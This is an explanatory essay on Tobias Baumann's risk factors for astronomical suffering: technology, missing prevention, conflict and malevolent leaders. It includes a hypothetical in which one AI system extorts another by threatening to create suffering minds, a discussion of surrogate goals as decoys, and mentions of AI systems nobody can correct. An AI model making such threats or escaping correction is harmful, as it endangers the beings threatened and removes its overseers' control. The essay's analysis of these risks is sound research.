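# Tobias Baumann's risk factors for s-risks

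## What suffering risks are and why Baumann looks for risk factors

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk that the future will contain suffering on a scale far beyond anything on Earth so far. S-risk researchers consider possible developments such as space settlement or the creation of artificial minds that can feel pain. Tobias Baumann, a researcher in this small field, co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering with Magnus Vinding. In *Risk factors for s-risks*, Baumann (2019) asked which conditions make such outcomes more likely or worse. He returned to the question in 2022 in a revised essay and a chapter of the book *Avoiding the Worst*.

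### How much suffering counts

In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) sets the threshold for an s-risk at several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today, which means something like a thousand times the current total or more.

Factory farming is not itself an s-risk, because the suffering of farmed animals is part of the current total and so can't exceed that total a thousandfold. Baumann (2017) still treats it as a small model of one. Nobody set out to hurt the animals, and most people don't approve of animal suffering as such. But the cheapest way to meet the demand for meat involves miserable conditions, and technical capacity and indifference were enough to create them. Baumann worries that the same thing could happen again with vastly more victims.

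Definitions of s-risks differ somewhat in how much suffering they require. In *S-risk FAQ*, Baumann (2017) defines them as risks of suffering that vastly exceeds all suffering on Earth so far, which is a much higher threshold than a multiple of current suffering. The FAQ also quotes an older definition, which requires the amount to be significant relative to expected future suffering. Under that definition, oddly, the more suffering you expect, the worse an event must be to count. Most of the scenarios that worry Baumann are large enough that it makes little difference whether they are compared with current or past suffering.

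S-risks overlap with existential risks, which threaten to wipe out intelligent life from Earth or to cut down its potential for good, but the two are different. An empty universe would be an existential catastrophe without any suffering in it. A flourishing civilisation that runs on suffering computer processes would be an s-risk, though its potential might be intact. Uncontrolled AI could be both. (If you think a future only fulfils its potential when it is free of severe suffering, every s-risk becomes an existential risk by definition. Baumann leaves that choice open.)

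Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. Incidental s-risks are by-products of other aims. For example, an advanced AI system might run enormous numbers of simulated minds to learn about human psychology, and those minds might be able to suffer. Agential s-risks involve someone who causes the harm on purpose, such as a party to an escalating war that threatens the worst outcome it can produce and then carries out the threat. Natural s-risks can occur without a powerful agent. Hunger, disease and predation among wild animals on a great many planets would count.

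Baumann classifies s-risks by their cause. If humans took wildlife to other planets while making them habitable, he would class the same hunger and predation as incidental. Natural s-risks worry him least, because nobody has observed life elsewhere and there is little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale. So it makes sense that his risk factors all concern what powerful agents do or fail to do.

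### Why not work on the scenarios themselves

Baumann thinks that trying to block the most alarming scenarios one by one is a poor place to start, mainly because the scenarios are guesses. Scholars in the Middle Ages could hardly have foreseen the atomic bomb, and the s-risks described so far may be only a small fraction of the total.

S-risks can also arise in many unrelated ways, which limits what blocking any one of them achieves. As a made-up example, if there were a hundred independent scenarios, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 9.5%. Blocking one scenario would lower that to about 9.4%.

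Vivid examples make matters worse because people tend to treat an example that comes easily to mind as more typical than it is (availability bias). Someone who has spent a year on one detailed story about a sadistic dictator will probably overestimate the risk from sadistic dictators. Baumann's typology therefore describes many scenarios briefly. Experience won't correct the bias, since nothing comparable to these scenarios has happened before.

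If s-risks have common causes, we can work on those causes without knowing which s-risk we are preventing. Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, restates Baumann's analogy with health: poor diet and lack of exercise are not illnesses, but they make many illnesses more likely, so general advice can protect people without an analysis of each disease. The 2019 essay, reposted as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, starts from disaster prevention instead. Inadequate governance doesn't cause any specific disaster, but it can hinder the response and so increase the damage.

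The medical analogy makes the approach look a little better supported than it is. Doctors know that exercise protects people because researchers have followed large numbers of people who exercise and people who don't. Vivarium's *Risk Factors*, a guide for health modellers, explains that the Global Burden of Disease study of worldwide ill health models only risk factors that meet a burden of proof for causality. Nobody can count s-risks across a sample of civilisations with and without cruel leaders. So claims about risk factors suffer from the same lack of feedback that makes scenarios unreliable.

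This is a smaller problem for risk factors than for specific scenarios, for two reasons. First, there is evidence for risk factors at smaller scales. Factory farming is an example of technology combined with indifference, and the regimes of Hitler and Stalin are examples of malevolent people in power. Second, the claim that hostility makes deliberate harm more likely assumes much less than a story about a particular war between particular powers, so it is more likely to be true. But the method still relies on scenarios. To decide that a condition belongs on the list, one has to think of ways it could lead to an s-risk, so the list may omit causes of s-risks that nobody has imagined.

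### Likelier or worse

Baumann's risk factors can raise the probability or severity of an s-risk. Health modellers make a similar distinction. According to Vivarium's *Risk Effects*, a factor may change how often people develop a condition, how often they recover from it, or how severe it is.

Space colonisation mainly increases the severity of s-risks, since it multiplies the number of beings who could suffer. Ignorance of s-risks mainly increases their probability, since people don't take precautions against dangers they haven't heard of. Baumann measures the seriousness of a risk by its expected value, which is probability times scope, so doubling either one has the same effect.

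The definition of an s-risk links its probability to its severity. Let *X* be the total amount of suffering in the future and *T* the threshold, so that the probability of an s-risk is P(*X* > *T*). Suppose some technology makes every bad outcome ten times larger. Outcomes already above *T* become more severe, and outcomes that had fallen just short of *T* now cross it, so P(*X* > *T*) also rises. Something like factory farming would be an s-risk if it were repeated across thousands of planets, because the total suffering would exceed *T* even if conditions for each animal were no worse than they are today.

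### Ord's and Beckstead's versions

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord developed a very similar idea for existential risks in *The Precipice* (2020). The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines an existential risk factor as one that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and an existential security factor as one that decreases it. It lists Baumann's essay as the analogous work on s-risks. The essay came out about a year before Ord's book, and Baumann credits a comment by the researcher Max Daniel as the inspiration.

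Ord borrowed this approach from global health, where researchers ask how much illness would vanish if nobody smoked. Ord asks how much existential risk would vanish if there were no prospect of war between great powers. He put the total existential risk this century at roughly one in six and thought that removing the prospect of such a war might reduce it by as much as a tenth, or more than one and a half percentage points. Such an estimate makes it possible to compare a risk factor with a specific risk, such as an asteroid strike. Baumann's 2019 essay gives no such estimate for any of its factors, and it is hard to see what one would be based on.

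Ord's definition also covers only probability. That is reasonable for extinction, which either happens or doesn't. But one s-risk could be a thousand times worse than another, so a definition without severity would leave out much of what Baumann cares about.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead had earlier asked a more general question about how to improve the far future. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) distinguished targeted attempts, such as stopping an asteroid, from broad ones, such as better education for talented young people. Broad attempts rely on ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail. Beckstead argued that if broad attempts work better, it becomes important to find out which kinds of causes have the largest beneficial ripple effects. The candidates included education, science, moral upbringing and the political system. In a talk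 the same year, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, Beckstead (2013) framed the choice as one between specific pivotal challenges and humanity's general capacity to deal with many possible ones.

Beckstead's argument for broad interventions resembles Baumann's argument against focusing on specific scenarios. The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* reproduces an example about someone in 1500 who reads about a telephone in a novel and wants future people to communicate well over long distances. Drafting telephone designs would be useless, but becoming a teacher or defending science against its enemies might help.

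Ord replied that the comparison with earlier centuries is misleading, because most of today's existential risk comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century, and people can now work on those directly. He added that broad efforts already receive tens of thousands of times more money than targeted ones. The first point has less force against Baumann, since we know much less about the technology behind a future s-risk than about nuclear weapons. The second applies to only some of Baumann's factors, because many people already try to prevent wars but very few try to prevent s-risks.

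Beckstead included better science among the things that make the future better, while Baumann puts advanced technology first among the things that could make it terrible. They also disagree about animals. Beckstead believed that reducing suffering on factory farms has very little effect on the far future. Baumann expects a society that takes animals seriously to be less likely to mistreat other kinds of beings. If he is right, taking animals seriously would have a very large effect on the far future.

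### The lists of 2019 and 2022

Baumann named four factors in 2019 and four in 2022, with some rearrangement in between.

| 2019 | 2022 |
| --- | --- |
| Advanced technological capabilities | Advanced technology and space colonisation |
| Lack of efforts to prevent s-risks | Lack of adequate prevention |
| Inadequate security and law enforcement; polarisation and divergence of values (two separate factors) | Conflict and hostility |
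| No separate factor | Malevolent actors |

The first two rows hardly changed. The heading now includes space colonisation, which the 2019 text had already discussed under technology. Security is now part of conflict instead of a separate factor. In 2019, it covered failures to stop people who want to do harm, up to a complete breakdown of the rule of law. It also covered the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack someone compared with defending against an attack.

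The 2019 version published by the Center on Long-Term Risk mentions cruel people in two places. They appear as bad actors whom weak law enforcement fails to stop, and as one possible result of diverging values, where some actors may want to hurt others out of hatred, sadism or vengeance. Malevolence became a separate factor after Baumann and David Althaus published a report on malevolent actors in 2020. The change matters because better policing can help against a violent criminal but not against a sadistic dictator who commands the police.

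The list has kept changing. Ajantaival gives six shared risk factors as examples, including incentives to ignore harm, and lists fanaticism alongside polarisation and conflict. So I wouldn't give much weight to there being four factors. The number matters mainly for Baumann's claim that the factors multiply one another, since splitting one factor into two changes which factors are multiplied.

### Rozas's objections to the definition

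The philosopher Mat Rozas mostly agrees with the book but, in *Review of the book* (2023), objects to its definition of an s-risk. Rozas thinks the threshold is arbitrary. The risk of hurting a finger tomorrow is clearly not an s-risk, and the risk of suffering spreading through the galaxy clearly is, but there is no obvious point in between where s-risks begin. Rozas also thinks the definition is too restrictive because it excludes the rise of industrial animal farming, and would rather define s-risks as possible futures with substantial amounts of suffering.

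The choice of definition matters little for most of the risk factors. Conflict, malevolence and a lack of prevention make large harms more likely whether the threshold is ten times current suffering or ten thousand times. Technology is the exception. Baumann thinks astronomical suffering is arguably possible only with advanced technology, which makes such technology close to a precondition. On Rozas's definition, existing technology is enough, as factory farming shows, and further advances would add to a danger that already exists.

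The other objection is that adding up mild discomforts can make a happy future count as a very serious s-risk. Suppose humanity settles the universe and everyone has a wonderful life, apart from a few minutes of very mild discomfort. If each person's discomfort counts as one millionth of a life in agony, the total for 10¹⁸ people equals a trillion lives in agony, more than a hundred for every human alive today. With enough people, the total passes any threshold. Rozas considers looking at average well-being instead, or at the number of lives that contain more bad than good, but concedes that these options have unpalatable implications too.

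This objection is more damaging to the list, because the "s-risk" in Rozas's example depends only on population size. Space colonisation would be enough to produce one without hostility, cruelty or any real neglect. Requiring the suffering to be severe avoids this problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), a talk by Max Daniel, defines an s-risk as one that would bring about "severe suffering on a cosmic scale". Mild discomfort then doesn't count however many people feel it, and the other three factors matter again, because they affect whether a large civilisation lets anyone suffer severely.

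## Advanced technology and missing safeguards

Technology comes first on Baumann's list because it limits how much suffering a civilisation can cause, whatever its values. People now kill about 70 billion land animals a year for meat, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, but they have no means of causing suffering on a thousand times that scale. Artificial minds that can suffer and the settlement of space could make that possible.

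### Artificial minds and other planets

Philosophers disagree about whether a computer program could ever suffer. If one could, Baumann expects its situation to be much like a farm animal's. Businesses would create such minds in large numbers because they were useful, and most people would find them too alien to empathise with. No one could settle whether they suffer, because there is no reliable test for sentience in something very different from a human brain. Many philosophers and scientists failed to recognise sentience in animals for thousands of years, even though animals cry out when hurt.

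Animals evolved to feel pain because it helps them learn what to avoid, and Baumann suspects that artificial learners might also learn more efficiently with negative signals. Researchers might run painful experiments on simulated people, and others might put sentient characters into violent games for fun. A farm needs land, feed and time to raise more animals, but someone with one suffering program can copy it a million times, and each copy may run much faster than a brain. So even a future confined to Earth could contain an enormous number of victims.

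Space settlement could repeat what happens on Earth on a far larger scale. Baumann gives figures of 100 to 400 billion stars in our galaxy and 100 to 200 billion galaxies, which makes at least 10²² stars if other galaxies resemble ours. Many of these are out of reach because the universe is expanding, but if even one star in a million in the Milky Way had a planet with as much suffering as Earth has now, the galaxy would contain 100,000 to 400,000 times the current total. Baumann doesn't regard large-scale settlement as the most likely future, and people may never want it even if it becomes feasible. He takes it seriously because a future with so many more beings matters a lot in an expected-value calculation, even if its probability is modest.

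Baumann explains the general danger of new inventions using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of technological progress to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that makes mass destruction far easier. For s-risks, the black balls are technologies that make it easy to create suffering or give someone a new reason to create it, such as simulations detailed enough to contain minds. The order of the draws matters for extinction, because a civilisation that develops a protective technology first may survive the black ball. Baumann thinks s-risks depend instead on what happens once a civilisation has developed every technology. If so, delaying one dangerous invention does little good unless the delay changes the values or institutions of the people who eventually have it.

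The same inventions could also prevent suffering. Cultured meat could make factory farms obsolete, and more advanced tools might let people help animals in the wild. Space settlers might relieve any suffering that already exists on other planets, though nobody has found life there.

Advanced technology makes nearly everything easier, so we can't predict what people will do with it from its arrival alone. Writers on AI use the term "giant cheesecake fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that something will happen because it has become possible. A superhuman AI could build enormous cheesecakes, but nobody should expect a future full of them unless someone wants one. Baumann accepts that, to avoid this fallacy, he must also explain why people would cause the suffering or fail to stop it.

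### Small probabilities and enormous stakes

Rozas objects that Baumann's reasoning leads to expected-value fanaticism, where a tiny probability of an enormous outcome dominates a decision. If we simply multiply probability by severity, preventing a bad enough s-risk becomes our top priority however unlikely it is. Rozas believes Baumann endorses this conclusion, which most people find very hard to accept.

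Rozas also reports that Baumann puts the probability of s-risks no lower than 0.001. If an s-risk means at least a thousand times current suffering, the expected amount is at least as large as all the suffering that exists today (0.001 × 1,000 = 1). Someone who accepts Baumann's estimate can take s-risks seriously without giving special weight to tiny probabilities, since people buy insurance against less likely events.

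Baumann's earlier work is also more cautious than Rozas's summary of the book. In 2020 he wrote of a "fine line" between taking expected values seriously and Pascalian reasoning, under which a stranger could talk you out of $100 today by promising an infinite reward tomorrow. He endorsed only moderate versions of the premises behind work on s-risks.

It is harder to say whether 0.001 is right. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues in *Non-Negligible* that the probability is too high to ignore, because many independent pathways lead to s-risks and because cruelty and indifference have caused mass suffering before. The historical claim is true, but Baumann's own approach gives us a reason to doubt that the pathways are independent. If s-risks share causes, they tend to occur in the same worlds.

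In the earlier example, a hundred independent one-in-a-thousand scenarios gave a 9.5% chance of at least one. Suppose instead that all of them require the same bad conditions, which have a 1% chance of arising, and that each scenario has a 10% chance if those conditions arise. Each scenario's probability is still one in a thousand, but the chance of at least one is now only about 1%. The numbers are invented, but shared causes would lower the total with other numbers too. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself. It adds that this is hard to know, since it thinks fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on s-risks.

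The worry about fanaticism applies again when someone chooses a career, because the choice depends on how much one person's work changes the probability. If the risk is 0.001 and a career removes a millionth of it, the chance that this career makes the difference is one in a billion. Baumann concedes that each person has less influence over a larger future, since vast numbers of later people will shape it too, and that this might even cancel out the larger stakes.

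Rejecting fanaticism also has drawbacks. Wilkinson (2020) argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* that anyone who rejects it must decline trade-offs that look attractive, such as accepting a slightly lower probability of success for a vastly larger benefit. A long enough series of these trades leads to a tiny chance of something enormous. Rozas admits that no good alternative to expected value theory exists yet, and suggests working on likelier but less severe risks, which count as s-risks under a looser definition.

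### What a small group could achieve

Baumann counts the lack of efforts to prevent s-risks as a risk factor in its own right. He argues that people could in principle avoid most s-risks if they wanted to, and that doing so often requires little sacrifice. If both claims are true, even a small group that cares about suffering can get much of what it wants by bargaining, because everyone else loses little by agreeing. The worst futures are then the ones in which nobody tries to prevent s-risks.

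The claim that the scenarios are avoidable is fairly safe, since most of them involve things that people or their machines do. It is also a weak claim, because an outcome that is avoidable in principle can still happen, as when Europe's governments failed to avoid the First World War.

In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, Baumann supports the claim about cost with the example of slaughterhouses. Most people care rather little about farmed animals, yet societies have adopted stunning before slaughter and basic welfare laws, which Baumann believes prevent a large fraction of the suffering that would otherwise happen. Future technology might make such compromises even easier. For example, cultured meat would do so if it tasted the same as conventional meat and cost no more.

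The strength of this argument depends on how much of a civilisation's output it would take to avoid suffering. If it took 1%, a group that controls 2% of the output could cover that in full and keep half its wealth. If it took 20%, the same group could cover only a tenth of it. The argument therefore works best when the share of resources needed is smaller than the share the concerned group holds, or when other people care enough to contribute.

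Factory farming is mixed evidence on whether societies will adopt safeguards against suffering. They have adopted some cheap measures but few expensive ones, and Baumann grants that the result is still horrific. His typology allows for agents who would prefer a suffering-free alternative but won't make the sacrifices it requires, which is a fair description of many people who buy meat. The same could happen with AI if painful training signals made systems learn much faster, because a company that did without them would fall behind.

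When someone wants a victim to suffer, as a sadist does, no humane method will give them the same result. The argument that suffering will be easy to avoid therefore applies mainly to incidental s-risks. It also assumes that the powerful have some reason to bargain with a minority. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Longtermism and animal advocacy* calls the idea that a little moral concern would be enough "possible but far from clear", and someone would still have to secure that concern and a working process for compromise.

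### How prevention fails

Safeguards are sometimes missing because nobody foresaw the danger. Humanity tends to deal with risks as they arise, which often works because the first victims alert everyone else. Baumann worries about s-risks for which that is too late, such as a powerful AI system that nobody can correct once it is running. People have to prepare safety measures for these risks in advance, which they will do only if they know about the danger.

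Competition can make people skip precautions they know about. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous AI capabilities, and said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to acknowledge any such change publicly. The policy allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards, but isn't evidence that it has done so. The clause covers dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, which governments already worry about. Developers would probably be quicker to drop precautions against suffering in software, since hardly any customers or regulators ask for them.

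Indifference is harder to fix with information, because the people in charge may already know about the suffering and be able to stop it. Most people's moral circle, the set of beings whose interests they take into account, barely includes farm animals or artificial minds. Many people who love dogs, for example, do nothing for pigs. Baumann thinks mild compassion would do much to prevent suffering only if it covers all sentient beings.

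Politics can also keep moral concern from leading to action. If a movement to protect animals or AI systems becomes too divisive, it may provoke a permanent backlash, after which even measures that require little sacrifice get no support. Where institutions are weak, a dominant faction can ignore everyone else's moral concerns.

### How a wider moral circle could backfire

In *How can we reduce s-risks?*, Baumann (2021) treats widening the moral circle, the obvious remedy for indifference, as a priority. But he warns that this could backfire if it draws altruistic movements into severe conflict, which is itself a possible source of s-risks.

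More compassion could also lead people to do the wrong things. Vinding's *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering* quotes the writer Brian Tomasik's observation that most people who care about wild animals conclude that we should preserve their habitats, which also preserves the hunger, disease and predation there. People who come to care about digital minds might likewise want to create more of them, and some of those minds could suffer. Threats to hurt simulated minds also work only on people who care about them.

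Rozas replies that these scenarios seem significantly less plausible than the ones in which a wider moral circle does a lot of good. This is probably right, but Baumann multiplies probability by severity, and a carried-out threat could be much worse than the neglect that compassion prevents. If harm were ten times less likely than benefit but a hundred times larger, advocacy would do more harm than good in expectation. That is a problem for Baumann, though it may not trouble Rozas, who is wary of such calculations.

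They mostly agree about what to do. Baumann still wants a wider moral circle. He wants advocates to avoid needless controversy and to promote views that prioritize reducing suffering, so that people who start caring about wild animals also ask what those animals' lives are like.

### Territories that nobody can invade

A society that cares about suffering also needs a way to stop people who don't. Bostrom describes the present world as semi-anarchic because it lacks effective global governance and can't reliably stop dangerous actors before they do harm. Baumann adds that nobody knows how to police a world full of autonomous AI agents.

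Baumann suspects that strong defences may be even worse than strong offensive weapons, which may tempt a state to strike first if it can safely destroy its rival. Suppose two territories, A and B, have defences that no army can break. If B's rulers fill their territory with suffering minds, A can object but can't invade or credibly threaten to. If B's defences were weaker, fear of A might have restrained its rulers.

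Baumann considers this fairly plausible for a civilisation spread across galaxies, because distance is a defence. The balance between attack and defence has shifted before. A Stone Age tribe could ambush its neighbours and kill them all, whereas a medieval army had to besiege a castle, and modern weapons have presumably favoured the attacker again. Baumann calls these vague impressions. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that the distances between space settlements could make it much harder for the settlements to cooperate on reducing s-risks.

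The argument assumes that A would help B's victims if it could. States have rarely gone to war mainly to protect another country's people, and none has done so to protect another country's farm animals. Strong defence also protects A's own citizens from conquest. It is worse overall only if it allows more suffering within territories than it prevents between them. That could well be true if B's rulers find it profitable to create suffering minds, since such an industry can last much longer than a war.

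In a footnote, Baumann says this factor may be irrelevant if a single power, perhaps a unified AI, controls the world, because it would have no rivals to deter. If that power were a dictatorship, though, nobody would be left to restrain it. Baumann thinks many separate actors could well persist for a very long time. Even if one power eventually takes over, actors from the earlier, divided world will have shaped it.

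### AI safety for the worst case

Most research on AI safety aims at alignment, which means getting AI systems to act reliably on human values. In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, Baumann instead proposes technical work to prevent the worst outcomes, whether or not the AI is fully aligned.

Alignment may not be enough to prevent s-risks, because people can want the wrong things. An AI serving a company that doesn't care about digital minds might create billions of suffering ones for research. Alignment may not be necessary either, since a misaligned AI could have goals that involve little suffering. Worst-case safety would try to keep AI systems from creating suffering minds as a means to an end, and to keep conflicts involving AI from ending terribly. This work partly overlaps with fail-safe design, which limits the damage if alignment fails, but an aligned AI might also need protection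 against extortion.

Baumann's suggestions in *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* include software that detects suffering, a cautious set of backup goals for an AI whose main goals fail, and a surrogate goal that would serve as a decoy for threats. He warns that many or even all of his suggestions may be infeasible. Researchers at Cambridge have built an AI system that assesses pain in sheep, but vets already had some idea of how sheep show pain, whereas nobody knows what signs of suffering to look for in a program.

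Baumann thinks it would be a striking coincidence if alignment research were also the best way to prevent s-risks. A commenter on the essay disagreed, arguing that a good method for giving an AI one goal might work for any goal, just as a search engine answers unrelated queries with the same algorithms. Someone replied that in practice people will use the method for human values or commercial goals, and few will use it to prevent s-risks.

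Baumann's economic argument is stronger. A powerful AI that doesn't do what its owner wants isn't much use, so companies will pay for alignment as the problem becomes clearer. They have no similar reason to pay for precautions that protect beings who aren't their customers.

### The moral status of AI systems

Some AI developers have nonetheless taken small precautions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025. That August it gave two of its models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, though it said it was highly uncertain whether they had any moral status. Baumann hopes mild concern will produce measures like this one, but it cost Anthropic almost nothing, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do if a precaution were expensive. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI argued the same month that research on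 AI welfare was premature and dangerous.

Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to both AI systems and animals. These laws make it harder for anyone to go to court in an AI system's own name. A state could still protect AI systems in other ways, just as it can ban cruelty to animals without treating them as legal persons.

Public opinion is less settled than these laws suggest. In a 2023 Sentience Institute survey, one in five US adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. In a more recent survey, most of the experts surveyed gave at least even odds that AI systems with subjective experience could emerge by 2050.

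If those experts are right, acting on moral concern could require much greater sacrifices. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, consider the possibility that the interests of near-future AI systems might outweigh those of humans. A society willing to spend 1% of its output on preventing digital suffering might still refuse to put the interests of AI systems above those of its own members. Asking it to do so is also likely to provoke the backlash that Baumann fears.

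## Hostility, conflict and malevolent people in power

The last two factors on Baumann's 2022 list are hatred between groups and people in power who want others to suffer. Either may cause even easy precautions to fail.

### From different values to hostility

In 2019, Baumann considered strongly differing values a risk factor in themselves, and a worse one when people had no understanding of other views. By 2022, he thought such differences mattered only in combination with intolerance. The later view is more accurate. Catholics and atheists disagree about God, abortion and life after death, but in many countries they share schools and parliaments peacefully. People with very similar values can also hate each other. Stalin had followers of Leon Trotsky executed, although they were communists too.

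The Center on Long-Term Risk version of the 2019 essay lists four ways divided values can lead to s-risks. Powerful factions may ignore everyone else's moral concerns, and some actors may come to want to hurt others. Groups may fail to compromise, and conflicts may escalate until someone does the worst thing they can.

Compromise also depends on what each side wants. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus, Harris and colleagues (2026) borrow an example about people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom. These two groups could agree on a society whose members are both very happy and very wise. No such arrangement could have satisfied both the Nazis and the Jews they wanted to eliminate. The Nazis' hostility was part of their values, so Baumann's two versions are more similar than they seem.

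### Why bargaining fails

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually a deal that both would prefer. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it and would suffer losses worth 10 from the fighting. Each can expect 40 from war (half of 100, minus 10), so both would do better with any split that gives each more than 40.

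Althaus, Harris and colleagues discuss five reasons why states fight anyway, drawing on the war scholars James Fearon and Christopher Blattman, and argue that ideological fanaticism worsens four of them. One reason is overconfidence. If both states in the example believe they have a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60 from war, and no split of 100 gives 60 to both. Sacred values can rule out a deal even when both sides judge their chances correctly, because someone who sees giving up any land as a betrayal won't accept money for it. Leaders who don't suffer the consequences of a war also have less reason to avoid one.

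The fourth reason is distrust. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more. War followed. Hatred worsens distrust because it makes threats more credible than promises. If someone thinks you are evil and deserve punishment, you will probably believe their threat to kill you but not their offer of help.

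The remaining reason is uncertainty about the other side's strength and resolve. Fanaticism doesn't obviously worsen this uncertainty, but the uncertainty helps explain how threats can lead to suffering that nobody wanted.

### Threats and surrogate goals

Suppose a powerful AI system, A, demands resources from another, B, and threatens to create a million suffering minds if B refuses. A doesn't care about the suffering, and chooses this threat only because B does. But B won't give in if it thinks A is bluffing, so A has a reason to commit in advance, perhaps by building a machine that will carry out the threat automatically. B has a reason to commit to refusing, since giving in once invites further demands. If each commits before learning of the other's commitment, a million minds will suffer although neither A nor B wanted them to.

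Baumann suggests a decoy called a surrogate goal, which would give A something harmless to threaten instead. For example, B's designers might make it want to prevent anyone from building a useless pyramid as strongly as it wants to prevent the suffering of a million minds. A could then threaten to build the pyramid. Suppose B gives in to nine threats out of ten, with or without the surrogate goal. A gains as much as before, but when B refuses, the only result is a pyramid. Without the surrogate goal, each refusal would lead to a million suffering minds, an average of 100,000 per threat.

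This can fail in several ways, for example if A doesn't believe that B really cares about the pyramid. B would have a reason to lie about that, since it could safely ignore threats against something it didn't care about. If A can't inspect how B works, it may stick with the original threat.

The designers also have to get the strength of the goal right. If B minds the pyramid less than the suffering, A can extract more by threatening to cause suffering. If B minds it more, or if pyramids take far fewer resources to build than suffering minds, B becomes easier to extort than it was without the goal. B might also decide that caring about pyramids is silly and remove the goal.

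Even a perfect surrogate goal doesn't stop the extortion, and B still gives in nine times out of ten. The surrogate goal also works only if the extortionist doesn't care which threat they use. Someone who hates B or enjoys suffering will prefer the original threat.

### The Dark Tetrad

Althaus and Baumann's 2020 report *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* defines malevolence using four personality traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellianism means manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with no concern for morality. Narcissism is an inflated sense of self-importance and a constant need for admiration. Psychopathy combines callousness and lack of guilt with boldness and impulsiveness. Sadism is taking pleasure in other people's pain.

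The traits tend to occur together, and everyone has them to some degree. Many people, for example, flatter their boss or enjoy a political opponent's embarrassment. Althaus and Baumann use "malevolent" only for people who have at least some of the traits very strongly. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 filmed as they died.

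Malevolent people often want power, and Machiavellianism may help them get it. They might be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders. The most dangerous ones are probably hard to study, because psychologists often find the psychopaths they study in prisons, and a callous person with good self-control may never go to prison or see a therapist.

Malevolent people in power could make several other dangers worse. They are more willing to make threats and less interested in peaceful bargaining, so their conflicts are more likely to escalate. They also take more risks. The head of an AI project who ignores warning signs could release a system that nobody can control, even without wanting to hurt anyone.

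### How strong the evidence is

Althaus and Baumann are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders worsen broad risk factors such as international conflict and political extremism, and they call the evidence "fairly weak". Much of the research they cite concerns ordinary people. For example, one study found that people with dark traits used more threats of punishment at work. Applying such findings to world politics requires a large inference.

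There is better evidence that individual leaders matter at all. Jones and Olken (2005), whom the report cites, studied national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of such deaths is largely chance, so a change in economic growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader. They found such changes mainly in autocracies. This supports the idea that it matters who the dictator is, but the finding is about economic growth, not mass murder, and it doesn't show which personality traits made the difference.

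A harder problem is that we judge leaders' characters after seeing what they did. Biographers look for cruelty in someone who killed millions and may overlook it in someone who governed well. Malevolence would therefore seem linked to atrocities even if the two were unrelated. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge this problem in a footnote.

Judgements of leaders made at the time were often wrong. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been mistaken to trust Hitler, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Truman also believed that Stalin would keep his agreements. These misjudgements support the report's claim that malevolent people are hard to recognise. They also mean that we can't easily check whether leaders' personalities predicted their crimes.

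The cases of Hitler, Stalin and Mao still provide some support, since some of the evidence concerns specific acts of cruelty and doesn't depend on a biographer's impression. But acts committed in office can't show that the leader was cruel before he gained power, because power may have made him cruel.

### Ideology as a rival explanation

Althaus and Baumann concede that fanatical ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger impact on history than individual personalities. They chose to study personality partly because tens of millions of people already oppose dangerous ideologies or work for political stability.

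They also argue that the two are hard to separate, because people with dark traits are more likely to support political violence and leaders have room to interpret an ideology. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism but did far less harm. The shared ideology makes this comparison useful, but both men took over a settled state decades after the revolution, so character wasn't the only difference between them and Stalin.

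In later work, Althaus, Harris and colleagues define ideological fanaticism as absolute certainty, hatred of an out-group seen as evil, and willingness to use any means. By this definition, Martin Luther King Jr. was not a fanatic, despite his strong convictions, because he was open to evidence and opposed violence.

They counted 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. The ten worst caused 68% of the deaths, and they judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of those ten. The exceptions are the First World War and King Leopold II's rule over the Congo, which they attribute mainly to geopolitical competition and greed.

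The evidence for fanaticism is less distorted by hindsight than the evidence for malevolence. Hitler published *Mein Kampf* years before he took power, and Lenin called for a bloody "war of extermination" in 1906. But many people have written violent tracts and never hurt anyone, so such writings are only a warning sign.

The figure of eight out of ten depends on debatable choices. Althaus, Harris and colleagues divided the Second World War into three entries, and they admit they aren't historians. Starting in 1800 also leaves out most of the Atlantic slave trade and most of the Arab and Islamic slave trade, each of which killed over 15 million people.

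Critics also objected to the exclusion of accidental famines and epidemics, arguing that counting only deliberate killings may select for people with murderous beliefs. Althaus replied that leaders can also kill deliberately for territory or profit, so the finding wasn't guaranteed. He said that including famines would add some British colonial ones, but also Mao's Great Leap Forward, which was a product of fanaticism.

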